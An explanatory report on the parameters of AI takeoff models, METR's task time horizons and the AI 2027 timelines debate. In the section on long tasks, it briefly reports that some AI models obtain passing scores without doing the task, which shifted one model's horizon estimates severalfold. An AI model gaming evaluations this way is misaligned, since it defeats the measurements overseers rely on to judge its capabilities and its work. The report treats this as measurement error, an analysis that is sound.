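# Uncertainty and empirical support for the parameters of AI takeoff and R&D acceleration models

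## What the models calculate and which numbers they need

AI takeoff models are mathematical models of how AI progress changes once AI systems do a large share of AI research. Forecasters use them to estimate when AI research will be automated and how fast AI would improve afterwards. Most are based on economists' models of innovation, in which research effort improves a technology and each improvement changes how hard the next one is to find. AI is an unusual case because the technology can itself do the research.

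*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting feedback loop. AI systems do research work, which has much the same effect as hiring more researchers. This larger workforce then produces better AI software, which does more research work, either because it can handle tasks that its predecessor failed at or because the same chips can run more copies of it. Some of this already happens. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. Writing code is only part of research, so that figure does not measure how much faster discoveries arrive.

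"Software" here covers algorithms, training data, code and research processes. Modellers focus on it because an improved AI system can contribute to further research almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. They call it a software intelligence explosion if the loop sustains an acceleration with no growth in the stock of compute (the hardware that trains and runs AI).

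Whether machines that can design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion depends on the size of a few numbers. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that they "unquestionably" would. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that progress can instead slow down, even after AI has replaced every human researcher, if each advance is sufficiently harder to find than the last or if research runs short of something that AI cannot supply.

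### Timelines and takeoff

The models estimate timelines and the length of takeoff. "Timelines" is the forecasters' word for the years in which AI will be able to do all the coding in AI research, all the research, or all cognitive work. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from one level of capability to a much higher one.

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses one model to estimate both how long takeoff lasts and when AGI arrives. It defines AGI as AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Takeoff starts when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it can readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that adoption would be profitable and that organisations could manage it within a year if they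 made it a priority. Davidson's median estimates were about 3 years for takeoff and 2043 for AGI. In simulations where AGI is easy to build, it arrives early and takeoff also tends to be short.

The takeoff estimate is essentially a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) needed to get from the 20% system to the 100% system. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude. In a toy version without any help from AI, the effective compute of the largest training run grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so this takes 8 years. Modelling human investment more carefully raised the estimate to about 12 years, and including AI automation of research and of the wider economy then reduced it to about 5. The median of 3 years came from a Monte Carlo simulation, which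 runs the model many times with parameters drawn from stated distributions.

Takeoff forecasts can use different start and end points, so readers need to check these before comparing forecasts. Davidson also guessed that the step from AGI to superintelligence (AI far above human level at practically every cognitive task) would take less than a year. Other writers use "takeoff" for this later step, so a "three-year takeoff" and a "takeoff of months" can be the same forecast.

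### The main models

- Davidson's compute-centric model (2023) simulates software, hardware and spending on training until AI can automate all cognitive work.
- Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) joins a similar account of AI development to a model of the world economy, in which a planner chooses how much to invest in AI.
- AI 2027 (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, came with separate timelines and takeoff forecasts. The timelines forecast extrapolated the length of task that AI can complete.
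- The AI Futures Model (December 2025), by the same group, puts both questions into one simulation that runs from automated coding to superintelligence.
- The economists' models of 2026 mostly give conditions for acceleration instead of dates. Cunningham and colleagues build on work by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek from earlier that year, and their rough calibration suggests that the loop is still too weak to sustain an acceleration but is getting stronger.

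### The law of motion

Many of these models share an equation that economists have used since Charles Jones's work on innovation in 1995. In the notation of Chan and colleagues it reads:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

The left side is the pace at which software quality, A, improves. Cunningham and colleagues define A by the compute needed to train a system of a given capability, so A doubles when that compute halves. By one simple measure, A grew by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, because the training time needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 fell by that factor.

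E is research effort, which combines human and AI labour, and λ (lambda) determines how much progress speeds up when more effort is added at once. With λ = 0.5, doubling the effort makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, because some of the added researchers duplicate work or wait for each other's results.

β (beta) stands for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, A^(−β) · E^λ. With β = 1 and a constant research staff, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate. If λ is 0.5 as well, the staff has to quadruple every time software quality doubles just to keep growth steady. A negative β would mean that earlier discoveries make later ones easier.

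Symbols and units differ between papers, so parameter values can't be compared directly. *GATE* uses the same equation with φ in place of β, but Epoch AI measures effort in dollars, and its default λ for software is 0.14. Chan and colleagues use 1.40, an average over three subfields of AI research. The units explain part of this tenfold gap, because Epoch AI started from 0.4 for human labour and scaled it down to convert labour into money. The rest is a real disagreement. A λ above 1 means that additional researchers make the others more productive, whereas duplicated effort would put λ below 1.

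### Exponential and superexponential growth

Growth is exponential when every doubling takes the same time, and superexponential when each doubling takes less time than the one before. A doubling time of d months corresponds to a yearly growth factor of 2^(12/d). For example, the doubling time of 4.5 months that Chan and colleagues use for training efficiency corresponds to a factor of about 6.3 a year.

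If AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays the same, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers. E is then proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes a constant times A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, meaning that the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, exceed 1. It slows down if λ is smaller. Growth is exponential only if λ and β are exactly equal, which would be a coincidence. The steady exponential progress of the past is not evidence that they are equal, because research staff and compute were growing fast the whole time.

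Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next two take 3.4 and 2.6 months, and after about 17 months software improves more than ten times as fast as at the start. If this series continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot happen, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. The equation can hold only for a limited time, so Epoch AI put a ceiling on software efficiency in *GATE*.

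Papers also define "intelligence explosion" differently. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only for the mathematical case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. They call the weaker condition, in which progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs, "self-sustaining acceleration". Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for any acceleration that packs years of progress into months or less.

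### Where the numbers come from

A parameter is a number used as an input to a model. Modellers have measured some parameters on AI, taken others from different fields, and set the rest by judgement.

Researchers have measured the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Several studies have found that the compute needed for a fixed level of benchmark performance halves every 9 to 16 months, and Epoch AI set the starting growth of software efficiency in *GATE* at 70% a year. Even this measurement is indirect, because researchers usually observe capability and compute, then attribute to algorithms any improvement that compute does not explain.

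Epoch AI took its starting value of 0.4 for λ from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, because Stockfish had by far the best data on research labour and results. Epoch AI then used the same value for research on computer hardware. The value may well be sound for Stockfish, but we cannot tell from chess data whether extra researchers have the same effect on progress in language models or chips.

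Davidson chose the factor of 10,000 by judgement. He thought anything from about one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible, with only weak guidance from biology and machine learning. At the toy model's rate of half an order of magnitude a year, takeoff would last 2 years at the low end of that range and 16 at the high end. Epoch AI kept a related parameter in *GATE* and conceded having only weak evidence for it.

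A few quantities have no usable estimates. Cunningham and colleagues reviewed each parameter in their model and found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI systems for their own research, and almost no evidence on how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI. They solved for the strength of response at which acceleration would sustain itself. When data are missing, this seems to me better than guessing a value, because researchers can compare later measurements with the threshold.

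### Doubt about numbers and doubt about equations

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of a number in an equation that the modeller accepts. Monte Carlo simulation deals with this kind of uncertainty. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises 10,000 draws of the parameters in Davidson's model and includes an analysis of which parameters matter most, though Epoch AI calls that analysis superficial. In Davidson's report, the middle 80% of simulated takeoffs lasted from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

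Structural uncertainty is doubt about a model's equations. More draws cannot reveal it, because every draw uses the same equations. Davidson tried to allow for it using his own judgement. His model left out sudden jumps in capability near AGI and various delays in training and deployment, so he widened his range to between 0.3 and 20 years. The median hardly changed, but the ratio of the top of the range to the bottom rose from about 16 to about 67.

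How algorithms and compute combine is an open structural question. Models usually assume that capability equals A · T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues propose a deliberately extreme alternative, min(A, T) · T, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. The two equations give the same result as long as A is no larger than T. But if T stays at 100 while A rises from 100 to 1,000, capability grows tenfold under the usual equation and doesn't change under the alternative. Because the software-explosion question is about what happens when compute stops growing, the choice of equation can matter more than any plausible error in β. Cunningham and colleagues think the usual equation has already been refuted by experiments in which algorithmic gains depended heavily on scale (Hans Gundlach and colleagues,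 2025).

It is also unclear what A should measure. Chan and colleagues say they do not know how to weigh efficiency (the same work for less compute) against capability (work that earlier systems could not do). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two separately, with capability as the share of research tasks that AI can perform and efficiency as the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. It separates them because the simpler benchmark model lets quantity always replace quality, which has the awkward implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT papers. If that is wrong, reducing the compute that AI needs will not by itself produce the research workforce that the single-A equation predicts.

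The law of motion also makes the questionable assumption that software improves continuously, whereas a large training run can take three months or more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines how the interval between rounds of research could change the course of an explosion. Economists have checked equations of this family against industries that grew by a few percent a year, but software that doubles every 4.5 months grows by more than 500% a year before any explosion begins.

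## The doubling time of task length

The length of software task that the best AI models can complete has grown exponentially since 2019, according to data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR calls this length a model's time horizon, and the doubling time is how long the best models' horizon takes to double. Many timelines forecasts, including the one for AI 2027, start from this trend. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also uses it, with a doubling time of four to seven months, to estimate how fast AI takes over research tasks.

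### From timed tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. It uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all scored automatically. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run about thirty times faster.

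METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks, and timed each attempt. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable timings.

Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail. Success rates fall as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve to this decline, separately for each model:

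p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task and s is the steepness of the decline. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The fitted values of h and s are those that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/s), so it is much shorter than the 50% horizon when the curve is shallow. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of just over one hour, which corresponds to an s of about 0.6. For earlier models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, with almost the same doubling time.

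A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours. It does not mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours, a misreading that METR (2026) corrected in a January post on the metric's limits. AI agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than a person. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it does not have an even chance on every 12-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks the estimates, gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always passed roughly a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

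### From horizons to a doubling time

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon, plotted against the model's release date. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this plot, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings in about six years. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line to all the frontier models in this period and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

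METR trusted this slope more than its estimate of any one model's horizon. If its tasks happen to be easy for AI given their length, all the horizons are too long by a similar factor, which raises the whole line on a log scale without making it steeper.

### Which models to include

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks, and calculated the doubling time for three periods. The table also shows how long it would take to get from the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 to horizons of one month and one year of full-time work. A month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings away, and a year is about 2,000 hours, which is 7.4 doublings away.

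| Models released | Doubling time | METR's interval | Growth per year | Time to a work-month | Time to a work-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 days (older suite) | 3.6× | 24 months | 4.0 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 days | 6.9× | 16 months | 2.6 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | none given | 17× | 11 months | 1.8 years |

The work-month horizon would arrive between January 2027 and February 2028, and the work-year horizon between late 2027 and early 2030. If each doubling came faster than the last, all these dates would be earlier. Neither horizon defines an automated coder, and forecasters disagree about how long a horizon one would need.

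METR computes its intervals by resampling task families, tasks and attempts, so they measure how much the estimate depends on which tasks were in the suite. They don't account for the choice of period, including whether GPT-2 and a model from 2026 belong on the same trend line. That choice matters, because the interval for models since 2023 excludes both of the other estimates.

A change in training may justify giving recent models more weight. From about 2024, AI companies used reinforcement learning to train models to carry out long sequences of actions, and Kwa and colleagues suggested that this could explain the faster growth. They thought such training would probably keep growth above the old trend, but said it might instead be a one-time gain that runs out once developers have made the easiest improvements.

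Short periods also contain few models. The 2024–2025 trend in the original paper used only seven, so a single unusual release could change it noticeably. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. A forecaster using the latest year's data would have had to change the parameter substantially each year.

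The estimates for short periods also depend on which tasks are used. With the older suite, the estimated doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new suite reduced both estimates by about a fifth, although the models were mostly the same. It lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

Doublings may also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Frontier models passed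 through most of the easy range in 2023 and 2024, which may explain some of the fast growth since 2023.

Even so, time horizons have recently grown faster than the full-series trend predicted. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, already a little above what the long-run trend implied. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks, and concludes that her forecast was much too conservative. The 131-day doubling time seems the best central estimate because it rests on more data than the 89-day figure and isn't tied to models from 2019. A forecast should still show the results for all three doubling times.

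### Errors in the level

An error in the current horizon usually matters much less than an error in the doubling time. METR (2026) reported in March that its curve-fitting software had mistakenly penalized steep curves. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Making up a 20% loss takes log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 doublings, which delays any later milestone by 29 days with the 89-day doubling time and by 63 days with the 196-day one. The choice between those two doubling times changes the date of a one-work-month horizon by 13 months.

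Kwa and colleagues gave a similar example with o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. At a doubling time of 218 days, the horizon would reach one month in 4.8 years. A doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8 years, whereas halving the starting horizon would add only 0.6 years.

Level errors can still be large enough to matter. Cotra reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The top of that range is 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which take about 16 months at 131 days each. This uncertainty is as important as the choice of period for the work-month, but less important for the work-year, where the choice of period makes a difference of more than two years.

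An error that applies only to the newest models can also affect the slope. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about 6.5 times. If only the latest value is 20% too high, the true doubling time between those two models is about 5% longer. METR's correction in March was of this kind because it changed the 50% horizons of earlier models less. METR calculated the three doubling times in January, before the correction.

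### Too few long tasks

The suite has few tasks long enough to test the best models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, none takes over 30 hours, and METR has human timings for just five of the 31. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of them can change the result. When METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 using only tasks it had never published, the horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from excluding the five tasks in RE-Bench, a public set of machine learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and the model is generally strong at optimisation problems of this type. METR therefore considers the scores legitimate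 and the drop a sign of how noisy the estimate is.

Human times are also noisy. METR found that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded times are probably too high, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the data, observed how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 should be 25–40% lower, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

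The logistic curve causes another problem because it predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When a model occasionally fails one, the fit flattens the entire curve. In one test, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. METR also tried other curves. The one that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit used the same steepness for all models and gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of a little over 8 hours.

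Cheating has become another source of error. Some models find ways to get a passing score without doing the task, and METR has to decide how to count those attempts. METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 were 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. The largest is about 25 times the smallest, a gap of 4.6 doublings or some 20 months of progress at the 131-day rate, so no forecast should start from just one of these estimates.

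In November 2026, METR published its latest evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Benchmark tasks and real work

Time horizons measure tasks by how long they would take a capable newcomer. In a small test on real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and AI success rates fitted the contractors' times better. On that evidence, a 12-hour horizon might correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work by an employee who knows the code. AI that can do a month of such an employee's work would then arrive 2.3 to 4.2 doublings later than AI that can do a month of a newcomer's work, a delay of 10 to 18 months at the 131-day rate.

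The tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues scored them on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear feedback or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average score was 3.2 and none was above 8, whereas they thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. AI success rates fell by about 8 percentage points with each additional point of messiness. They improved equally fast on the messier and cleaner halves of the suite, so within this range messiness seems to lower success rates without slowing their improvement.

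Other benchmarks also show fast growth. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests and software, with doubling times of two to six months. These are mostly tidy problems too, so they don't show how fast horizons are growing on ordinary work.

OpenAI has reported that its agents independently completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article in the Russian technology press. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting a curve of the type METR uses to each pair of percentages gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours by the autumn. These horizons are far below those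 on METR's suite, but their growth implies a doubling time of roughly five months, in line with METR's trend.

The same two curves put the 80% horizon on these tasks at only about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in the autumn. These estimates are long extrapolations, because all four of OpenAI's percentages are far from 80%. Ramez Naam similarly argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If they now give agents harder tasks, the figures understate the growth. Still, forecasts that depend on reliable AI workers should not assume that the 80% horizon on real work doubles as fast as the 50% horizon on a benchmark.

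Thomas Kwa, the lead author of the original paper, left time horizons out of his February 2026 timelines model (METR: *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*). He considers the metric too poorly defined to show whether its growth is speeding up. His model starts from software efficiency and the share of research tasks that AI can automate, but he describes his values for these as basically educated guesses.

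### Compute and software behind the trend

Training compute has also grown exponentially since 2019, so the trend in horizons may depend on compute budgets that cannot keep growing at the same rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled what a slowdown would do. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithms improve according to the usual law of motion, with the compute used for experiments as the only research input. If compute for training and for experiments both grow at a rate g, the horizon grows at the rate

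γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. The "1" in the brackets represents larger training runs, and λ/β represents better algorithms. Because g multiplies everything, halving the growth rate of compute doubles the doubling time.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ using two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes built with essentially the same algorithms, so differences in their horizons mostly reflect compute. The estimate of γ was about 0.45, which means that ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, with some flattening at the top. Two families are a small sample, and Whitfill and colleagues do not treat the result as decisive.

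We can use this value to roughly divide the trend into compute and software. With a doubling time of seven months, the horizon grows 3.3-fold a year, which at a γ of 0.45 requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms contribute a factor of 3.5, which leaves a factor of about 4 for larger training runs. On a logarithmic scale, software and compute each account for about half of the growth. But the 95% interval for the algorithmic factor runs from 2 to 37, so the true division could be quite different.

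In this model, algorithmic progress depends on experiments that need compute, so it slows when compute growth slows. An equal split therefore does not mean that half of the growth could continue without more compute. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers as a second input, halving the growth of compute still reduced horizon growth by about 45%.

They applied the model to OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. The 50% horizon then reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success the delay is seven years, because the 80% horizon is further from one month when the slowdown begins. The delays are longer if γ falls as compute grows, as the flattening in the data might suggest. For a one-week horizon at 50% success, the delay then rises from two years to seven.

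The paper's forecast assumes that researchers, human or AI, do not limit algorithmic progress. The paper acknowledges that this assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, so the forecast is not evidence against one. The model also assumes that the seven-month doubling time stays constant. If the faster growth since 2024 is real and compute growth did not speed up to match, something else must have contributed, such as the new training methods.

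The starting point has also changed. The time horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, and even with the 196-day doubling time it would reach one work-month by about February 2028, roughly when OpenAI's projected slowdown in compute growth begins. The slowdown would then mainly delay the work-year horizon.

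## Whether each doubling comes faster than the last

With a fixed doubling time, the time horizon would reach one work-year between late 2027 and early 2030, depending on which AI models are used to fit the trend. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, the horizon gets there sooner and, mathematically, eventually becomes infinite. Timelines models therefore need a second parameter for how much shorter each doubling is than the last. This shape parameter can move a forecast by years, and no one has measured it well.

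### How shrinking doublings add up

Suppose the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction α less time than the one before. The doublings then take T, T(1 − α), T(1 − α)² months and so on. The first n of them together take

T · (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

months. As n grows, (1 − α)^n shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds T/α. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 10 times the first doubling time. At 5%, they fit into 20 times the first doubling time. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months at 10% and after 90 months at 5%.

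The table below starts from a 15-minute horizon and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, the central values in the AI 2027 timelines model. The two finite targets are the horizons that the model's two main forecasters thought a fully capable AI coder would need.

| Growth | To 1.5 work-months | To 10 work-years | To infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 45 months | 73 months | never |
| Each doubling 5% shorter | 36 months | 51 months | 90 months |
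| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |

The two horizon targets differ by a factor of 80. Under exponential growth, the higher one takes 28 months longer to reach. Under the 10% rule, it takes only 8 months longer, so the choice of target matters little to a forecaster who is confident in that rule.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". It defined this as an AI that can do any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and that is efficient enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its compute. The group's later model uses a less demanding milestone, an automated coder, which only has to replace the coding staff.

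The simpler of their two methods extends METR's trend in 80% horizons. Each run of the simulation counts the doublings needed to get from 15 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon) to the horizon a superhuman coder would need. It converts the doublings into months using one of three growth curves. It then adds time for making the AI fast and cheap (a median of 4 months) and subtracts the lead of companies' internal models over public ones (1.2 months). Finally, it shortens the total to account for AI speeding up research along the way.

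| Input (80% ranges in brackets) | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exponential growth | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5–9) | 4.5 months (2.5–9) |
| Horizon needed | 10 years (1 month–1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours–2 years) |
| Starting horizon | 15 minutes, no range | 15 minutes, no range |

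The 10% figure also had no range. Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039. The second method, "benchmarks and gaps", started from the date when AI would match the best human experts on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning problems. It then added separate estimates of how long AI would take to gain the abilities it still lacked, such as handling large codebases. Lifland trusted this method more, and it gave him a median of December 2028.

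In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that AI 2027's timelines model had little conceptual justification and fitted past data poorly. Peter Johnson, who had run the model's code, reported some of the same problems. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, paid each of them $500. Its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts several of the corrections but defends superexponential growth.

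### Arguments for the curve

Lifland and Jurkovic gave two main reasons for thinking that growth might be superexponential. First, METR had found horizons doubling about twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole period since 2019. Second, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller for people than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, though Lifland and Jurkovic were unsure whether this would carry over to AI.

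titotal found both reasons weak. The recent speed-up could equally be a switch to a faster exponential trend or a one-time gain from new training methods. As for the second reason, the 10% rule means that going from one month to two takes about 63% as long as going from one day to two, and the forecast offered no measurement to support a figure like that. titotal suspected that longer tasks are especially hard for language models, which learn from examples, because examples and tutorials for short tasks are much more common. An amateur can often get through a week-long job by following tutorials, whereas a year-long project needs someone with years of experience.

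The forecast also had the effect of release delays backwards. It suggested that correcting for the shrinking delay between finishing a model and releasing it would make the trend look more superexponential. But if companies once held models back for seven months and now hold them back for one, release dates make progress look faster than it was. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

Johnson objected that the model used the same evidence twice. It assumed that AI was already speeding up research, which could by itself explain METR's faster recent trend, so the trend gives no further support to a built-in superexponential curve. Lifland replied that these are separate effects and that a model should include both. They could both exist, but one speed-up in the data is poor evidence that they do.

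In its reply, the AI Futures Project agreed that the recent speed-up was weak evidence and that its original reasoning had been underdeveloped. But it still concluded, for two conceptual reasons, that a 45% probability of superexponential growth had been too low.

The first argument for faster doublings is that a sufficiently capable AI should have an infinite horizon. Horizons measure a task's length by how long people take to do it, so an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length might never fall below 80% success. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point. Kwa and colleagues made the same observation in the paper that introduced time horizons.

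titotal thought an infinite horizon made little sense, since it seems to require tasks that take a person forever. The AI Futures Project answered that the AI only has to keep up with people at any given length. It asks readers to imagine human coders sped up 100 times, who could make 100 attempts at a task in the time allowed for one. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and the coders could recognise a correct result, they would succeed 87% of the time. The reply concedes that success might still fall below 80% on extremely long tasks, but considers this less likely.

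The second reason is that short tasks depend heavily on specialised knowledge, which AI has to acquire piece by piece, while long tasks depend more on planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. People use these skills repeatedly within one project. An AI that improves at them should improve on many long tasks at once, so doublings should become easier as horizons grow.

The infinite-horizon argument is fairly convincing that growth eventually becomes faster than exponential, but it doesn't establish when. Growth could stay close to exponential until well after AI has automated coding. Neither argument supports the assumption that each doubling gets easier by a constant percentage, and Lifland's own intuitions don't fit it. He estimated how hard different steps are before checking what his answers implied for the model. Comparing steps of hours with steps of weeks implied that each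 doubling gets 7% easier, while comparing weeks with years implied 30%. He kept the constant rate because he found no better function that was about as simple.

### A starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds

Under the superexponential curve, the horizon becomes infinite at time T/α whatever its starting value. titotal cites a Reddit user's test that lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still around mid-2026, and the median only moved to 2035. The lower start adds 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at 4.5 months each. In the superexponential runs, the extra doublings still fit into the same 45 months.

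Johnson showed how strongly this assumption affected the forecast. Superexponential runs made up 40–45% of the total and mostly gave the earliest dates, so they largely determined the median. In these runs, with first doubling times of 2.5 to 9 months, the horizon becomes infinite within 25 to 90 months, even before the model adds any speed-up from AI. Johnson argued that the forecasters should have put such an influential assumption at the front of the forecast and published tests of it. Lifland agreed that they could have highlighted it more, and that the model behaved unreasonably when the horizon started very low.

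The AI Futures Project later gave a fuller defence. It argued that if growth is superexponential, the doubling time depends on the current horizon, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. This shifts the whole curve later. The defence seems sound, but it means users cannot safely change one input at a time. A forecaster who replaces 15 minutes with a newer measurement must also re-estimate the current doubling time.

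### Running the model backwards

titotal also ran the model backwards from 2025 to see whether it reproduced earlier data. With AI's effect on research included, the superexponential curve missed METR's past horizons badly, and the exponential curve matched them only loosely. The backward run also gave AI a speed-up factor of about 0.6 for 2022. A factor below 1 would mean that AI tools had made research slower.

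The main cause was a bug in how the model interpolates the speed-up, which rises from about 1.1 at the start to 8.5, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder. Lifland meant to interpolate the gain above 1, which would make the halfway value 1 plus the geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5, or 1.87. The code instead took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. This exaggerated how much AI would help before it could fully automate coding. Fixing the bug alone delayed the median by nine months.

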